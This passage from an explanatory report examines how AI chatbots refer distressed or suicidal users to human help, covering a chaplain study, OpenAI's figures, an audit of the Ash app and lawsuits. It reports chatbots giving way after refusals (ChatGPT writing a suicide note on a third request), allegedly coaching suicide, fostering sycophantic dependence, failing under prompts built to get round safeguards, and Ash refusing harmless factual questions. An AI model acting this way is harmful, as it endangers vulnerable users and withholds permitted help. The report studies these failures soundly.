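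Professional bodies for chaplains have only begun to write rules on AI. According to Winiger and colleagues, the Association of Professional Chaplains in the United States has published ethical guidelines on AI for people applying for board certification. It has also set up a task force, ETHOS (Ethical Technology for Human Oriented Spiritual Care), to develop best-practice guidelines. The guidelines for applicants don't cover when a chatbot company should refer a grieving user to a chaplain.

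### Chaplains who built chatbots

In *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (Wester, Cox and colleagues, 2026), eighteen university chaplains from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden each built four chatbots with OpenAI's GPT Builder, which customises ChatGPT from plain instructions. One chatbot was for any student they might meet, and the others were for three fictional students: Maya, whose sense of identity was changing; Leo, who was grieving; and Samira, who wanted support in her faith. The researchers interviewed the chaplains before and after they built the chatbots, and sorted their comments into four themes.

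One chaplain called listening "technique number one", and others described using silence, eye contact and attention to what a student avoids saying. A text chatbot answers at once. When one chaplain typed that they had recently lost their mother, the chatbot sent back about 300 words.

The chaplains used "connecting" to mean the warmth and trust that come from being with another person. They mentioned tone of voice, facial expressions, the arrangement of the room, and a pride ribbon that shows a student they're welcome. One chaplain thought a chatbot's advice was good but felt no connection, and said that something heals when two people sit next to each other.

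Carrying means taking on some of a person's burden and some responsibility for what happens to them. A chaplain who had struggled with loss could offer Leo "a meeting between two lives", which a chatbot can't do because it has no life of its own. Another chaplain pointed out that a chatbot takes no responsibility for the information it gives. The company behind it may have legal duties, but it won't keep Leo in mind afterwards.

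The complaint about "wanting" was that the chatbots were too eager. They kept asking for more information and produced lists of suggestions, and one chaplain felt that they wanted to be liked. Chaplains try to hold a conversation without a goal and without treating the student as a problem to solve.

This last complaint can be right even though clinicians in the tests of suicide risk criticised chatbots for asking too little. The chatbots asked plenty of questions that kept the conversation going but too few about danger. A chatbot could ask the widow whether she is thinking of killing herself. If she isn't, it could write two sentences and leave her room to talk. The study offers little guidance on suicide because its fictional profiles were about identity, grief and faith.

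A developer could fix some of what the chaplains disliked by instructing the chatbot to write less and ask one question at a time, but instructions can't give it a body or a past. Connecting and carrying are therefore the better reasons for a referral, which could tell the person that a chaplain can sit with them and meet them again next week.

One chaplain had seen students who talked to Snapchat's AI and still came for counselling. Another said students chose a chaplain because they didn't want to be judged or diagnosed. Such students might ignore a referral to a therapist but accept one to a chaplain, although a few chaplains' recollections aren't enough to estimate how many would.

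The chaplains spent about five minutes on each chatbot and had little experience with the technology, so better-designed chatbots might have impressed them more. They were also judging a possible competitor. They may be right that the chatbots lack something, but no students took part, so the study can't show whether students would miss it. Wester and colleagues also cite other research in which people rated AI as more compassionate than humans.

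### Preparing someone to see a chaplain

Smith and colleagues' framework, SPIRIT, says more about what has to happen before spiritual care can begin. They combined their interviews with material from earlier design workshops involving patients, caregivers and others connected with CaringBridge, a website where people post updates about serious illness. They define spiritual care as a form of companionship that supports a person's sense of meaning, purpose and inner strength. It has three prerequisites:

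- openness to care, which a need for control or a denial of what has happened can block
- a safe space, for the helper as well as the person in distress
- an ability to work out what one needs and put it into words

The framework also lists six things for a designer to consider: loving presence (calm attention without judgement), meaning-making (helping someone make sense of what has happened), how much technology is appropriate, where the people are, how well they know each other, and when the care is needed. Participants disagreed about how much technology can convey. Some thought nothing could replace a person at a deathbed, but one described a relative at the Western Wall in Jerusalem praying for a dying man over a video call.

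SPIRIT is based on interviews and workshops, so it offers ideas to test but can't show that a chatbot designed this way would help anyone. Two of its authors, Smith and Nourriz, also worked on the Delphi study, so the two sources are less independent than they look.

A chatbot seems most likely to be useful with the third prerequisite. One workshop participant said people sometimes don't know what they need until someone else brings it up. The widow may never have thought of a chaplain, or may assume she would have to start praying again before seeing one. A chatbot could tell her she wouldn't have to, ask what she would want a chaplain to understand, and help her write it down. She might write a single sentence, such as "I'm angry with God and I can't say so at church", to read aloud when she arrives.

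## Records of real use: company data, audits and court cases

Researchers, clinicians or language models wrote nearly all the user messages in the tests described so far. Chatbot companies hold records of what real people typed and what the chatbot answered. Outsiders see only a small part of these records, usually when a company publishes figures or a family finds a dead relative's conversations.

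### OpenAI's figures

The main figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The widow, who wrote only that she wishes she had died with her husband, probably wouldn't count towards the 0.15%, though her message might count towards the 0.05%.

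OpenAI did not give a total number of users. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) uses a figure of 900 million weekly users, 0.15% of which would be about 1.35 million people.

Many more people seem to use ChatGPT for less acute problems. Thomas Insel told KFF Health News that, according to OpenAI engineers, 5 to 10% of its roughly 800 million users at the time relied on it for mental health support. If this second-hand figure is roughly right, at least thirty people use ChatGPT for this for each one who shows signs of planning suicide. OpenAI has published figures on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on AI, but not on grief or loss of faith, so its figures can't show how many bereaved people write to ChatGPT.

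OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Scored automatically, the updated GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August 2025 version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the model should do better in ordinary use. In real conversations, the company estimated that replies falling short of its standard had become 65% less common, but it didn't publish the rate before or after. If 1% of those 1.35 million people still got such a reply, that would be 13,500 people a week.

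None of these figures measures how often ChatGPT refers people to human care. OpenAI trains it to direct suicidal users to crisis lines, but the scores combine several safety conditions, and a reply could presumably fail for reasons unrelated to referral. The scores also measure compliance with OpenAI's rules, which clinicians may not share. The company's own experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time on whether replies were desirable.

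In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses to suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% in its tests of long single conversations. It again left out the starting rate, and it didn't update the 0.15% figure.

### False alarms

A company has to identify the users at risk before it can do more than have its chatbot suggest a phone number, for example by asking a trained person to step in. This is hard because they are a small share of all users. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

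Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% still applies. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both of the detector's rates are assumptions, not measurements of a real system.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1.62 million | 0.18 million | 1.8 million |
| Not at risk | 12 million | 1,186 million | 1,198 million |

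Only about 12% of the people the detector flags are at risk, even though it sounds accurate. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 13.6 million flagged users, the company would need about 28,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

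A second check would reduce the false alarms. In the mental health app Ash, a fast model flags anything that might be about suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then checks those flags to remove false alarms. If a second check in the example kept 90% of the correct flags and removed 95% of the wrong ones, about 1.5 million correct flags and 0.6 million wrong ones would remain. But the system would miss about 340,000 people at risk, up from 180,000.

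Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Asking 12 million extra people whether they are thinking about suicide would do little harm, whereas sending police to their homes would do great harm. The 988 Lifeline already asks everyone who contacts it. A detector should have to be much more accurate to alert a relative than to prompt a question.

OpenAI's 0.15% estimate may include false alarms. If its detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, and OpenAI didn't correct for this, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. The estimate also leaves out people who are planning suicide but never say so explicitly, so the true share could be higher or lower.

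### An audit of 20,000 conversations

Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, has looked at its own users' conversations in more detail. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), the audit that Insel described in his column, sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to let researchers use their data. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot.

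In three of the 800 conversations that the LLM judge flagged, clinicians confirmed a risk of self-harm and neither the chatbot nor the banner had given any crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues report this share, 0.38%, as the system's false negative rate.

They describe this as a lower bound, because nobody checked the 19,200 conversations that the judge hadn't flagged. If one in a thousand of those contained a risk that the whole system had missed, there would be 19 more failures. The December review was also less likely to find failures, because it set a higher threshold for sending conversations to clinicians. The judge examined each conversation four times, and one flag was enough in September, but December required three. All three known failures came from September.

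The 0.38% also differs from a normal false negative rate, which is the share of people truly at risk whom a system misses. The denominator includes all 800 flagged conversations, but clinicians found no risk in 264 of them. Leaving those out raises the rate to 0.56%. Some of the 456 conversations that the classifier caught may also have been false alarms, since clinicians didn't review them.

None of the three failures involved suicidal thoughts. In one, the only sign of risk was the letters "SH" in the user's last message. In another, Ash helped the user resist an urge to self-harm but didn't give a hotline number, and the user left a comment thanking it. In the third, Ash persuaded the user to commit to contacting another person but didn't name a hotline. Ajmani and colleagues, who want chatbots to act as bridges to human support, might prefer that commitment to a hotline number alone.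 The audit measured whether crisis resources appeared, so it could also count a poor referral as a success.

Ash seemed to do worse in published tests than in real use. In one test, it gave harmful replies to 10% of suicide and self-harm prompts after a follow-up message designed to get round its safeguards. In another, it directly answered McBain and colleagues' 30 questions about suicide 11% of the time. Stamatis and colleagues argue that tests can therefore give a misleading picture of real use.

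They have a point, but the comparison is unfair. The tests counted harmful or direct answers, whereas the audit counted missing crisis resources. The test prompts were often deliberately difficult, and the tests left out Ash's separate classifier. A direct answer isn't necessarily a failure, either. McBain's safest questions are factual, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. Ash answered these directly only 5% of the time, while GPT-5 always did, so Ash seems overcautious.

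Real conversations contain things that test writers are unlikely to invent. One user made up a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot recognised it and gave crisis resources.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found her conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR the nearly 1,800-page record. Rottenberg had used ChatGPT for recipes and job applications. She had also pasted in a popular set of instructions that made it act as a therapist called Harry.

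When Reiley's daughter told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, it advised her to talk to a therapist, ask a doctor about medication, write down emergency contacts and call 988. It is unclear whether she ever contacted 988. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, "probably because it was a lot of bullet points".

The chatbot advised Rottenberg to find a therapist, but she already had one, who didn't know that she was suicidal. She needed help telling the therapist. A study that only counted referrals would still have scored the reply as a success. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, said that the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell anyone and helped her find a way to do it.

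Reiley also criticises ChatGPT for never assessing how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide. It twice refused to write a suicide note, but wrote one when she asked a third time. (Giacomazzo, in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*, describes this as helping to edit the note.)

*She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Reiley doesn't believe ChatGPT caused the death of her daughter Sophie, but does believe that without it, Sophie would probably have revealed more to the people around her and might still be alive. That is plausible, but nobody can check it, because Sophie was so ashamed of her illness that she might instead have told no one.

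Reiley and her husband chose not to sue. OpenAI told NPR that the situation was heartbreaking and that the company had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts. The experts Chatterjee interviewed think general chatbots have become much safer since Rottenberg died.

### Wrongful death suits

The parents of Adam Raine, the teenager after whom California named its law, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his suicide. His father told a Senate hearing that the chatbot had begun as a homework helper and become "a confidant and then a suicide coach" (Fortune, 2025). Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer had used the companion app Character.AI, also spoke at the hearing.

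Two of the Raines' allegations, reported in Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, bear directly on referral. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from seeking help from his family, and that OpenAI didn't intervene even though its system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. If the second allegation is true, better detection alone wouldn't have been enough, because the company didn't respond adequately to what its software had already found.

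The 377 flags don't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about Adam, since software can score every message without a person reading the results. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators originally looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence, and weren't yet searching conversations for self-harm.

Shortly after the Raines sued, OpenAI published a response acknowledging that ChatGPT could give answers that went against its safeguards, and said it was working to keep those safeguards reliable in long conversations. It also said it had sometimes failed to block content because its classifier underestimated how serious it was. These admissions make it more believable that a long conversation could go badly wrong, but they don't establish what happened in Adam's. In September 2025, the company said it was beginning to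 pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before replying, because these apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). This may improve the chatbot's replies, but it doesn't connect the user with another person.

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune (2025)). PolitiFact describes a suit by the family of Zane Shamblin, a Texan who died at 23. The family says his conversations about recipes and coursework became intense emotional exchanges after GPT-4o came out.

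In another case, Austin Gordon told ChatGPT after a break-up that he still loved his former girlfriend, and it replied, "Keep coming back here when you need," according to 404 Media. It also told him that he could keep talking to it whatever he did. The reply invites him back to the chatbot rather than to a friend or a therapist, and if it was typical of the replies he got, ChatGPT was failing to refer him. However, the counselling codes would have a helper stay with someone in distress, and a reply like this could be part of doing so.

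Complaints and news stories quote the messages that support their account, and a company's defence can be just as selective, so readers can't tell from one quoted reply whether it was typical. To judge the referrals in any of these cases, a researcher would need the whole conversation, including what the person wrote after each suggestion of human help.

### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), their main allegations are that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then coached people to harm themselves and others, reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Florida had already sued in June, and British Columbia in September.

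OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system could be perfect. It had launched ChatGPT for Teens in August.

The eight suits rely on consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). So a court could decide that OpenAI misled the public about safety without deciding how often ChatGPT should refer a suicidal user, or whether its referrals work. The suits may still provide useful evidence if they force OpenAI to disclose internal records.

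A few days before the states sued, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of a more specific failure. A parental alert is one of the few ways ChatGPT can bring another person into a crisis. If it fails, a suicidal teenager may be left with only the chatbot's advice to contact someone.

### Why the cases can't give a failure rate

These cases became public because someone died or was seriously harmed and a relative or lawyer decided to pursue it. A person who saw the 988 number on the screen, called it and felt better has no reason to sue. Dividing the number of known deaths by the number of users therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT's referrals fail.

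A death after long conversations with a chatbot also doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. When more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, some would die even if every reply they received were excellent. Chatbots may also contribute to deaths that never become public, because the family can't open the account or doesn't know about the conversations, as Rottenberg's parents didn't for months.

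The cases are better evidence of how referral can fail. Rottenberg's case shows that a chatbot can name all the usual services without addressing the person's reason for avoiding them. This failure is worth testing for, even if it turns out to be rare.

Selection affects the company figures too. Slingshot's audit covered only people who had chosen a mental health app and agreed to share their data. The audit's judge flagged 4% of their conversations, but that figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15%, which is a share of weekly users and is based on a higher threshold. OpenAI's figures cover all its users, but the company chose the definitions, the tests and which results to publish.

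### What happens after a referral

If ChatGPT gives the widow the 988 number and she calls it, she reaches a crisis centre that has no link to her ChatGPT account and may never learn that a chatbot suggested the call. OpenAI has a record of ChatGPT's reply and of anything she types afterwards. If she types nothing more that night, the record looks the same whether she called the line, fell asleep or harmed herself.

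OpenAI could learn a little more about whether people act on a referral by counting how many tap a crisis link in the app and looking for later messages in which they say what they did. Outsiders have neither kind of data. The yearly counts that California will require won't show whether people called, because they cover only the referrals issued.

Reiley wants OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. Altman has refused to release them without the users' consent, according to Giacomazzo, and said of suicide and chatbots that "experts also aren't sure what to do". Reiley replied that researchers have been asking for this kind of data.

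Altman's concern about privacy is reasonable. Many people confide in a chatbot because they expect nobody else to read what they write. But dead users can't give consent, so under his rule these conversations will stay closed unless OpenAI asks people while they are alive. Slingshot asked its users in advance, and enough of them agreed for it to audit 20,000 conversations. OpenAI could offer the same choice and let users decide separately whether researchers may read their conversations after they die.

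Even full access to the conversations wouldn't show who followed a referral, because the call or appointment happens elsewhere. Researchers who study crisis lines phone callers a couple of weeks later to find out. A chatbot could ask returning users whether they had reached someone, but only some would answer, as in the Koko trial, and the company would have to count everyone else as unknown rather than assume they were safe. If the company also varied the wording of referrals at random, it could learn which wording led more people to report reaching someone.
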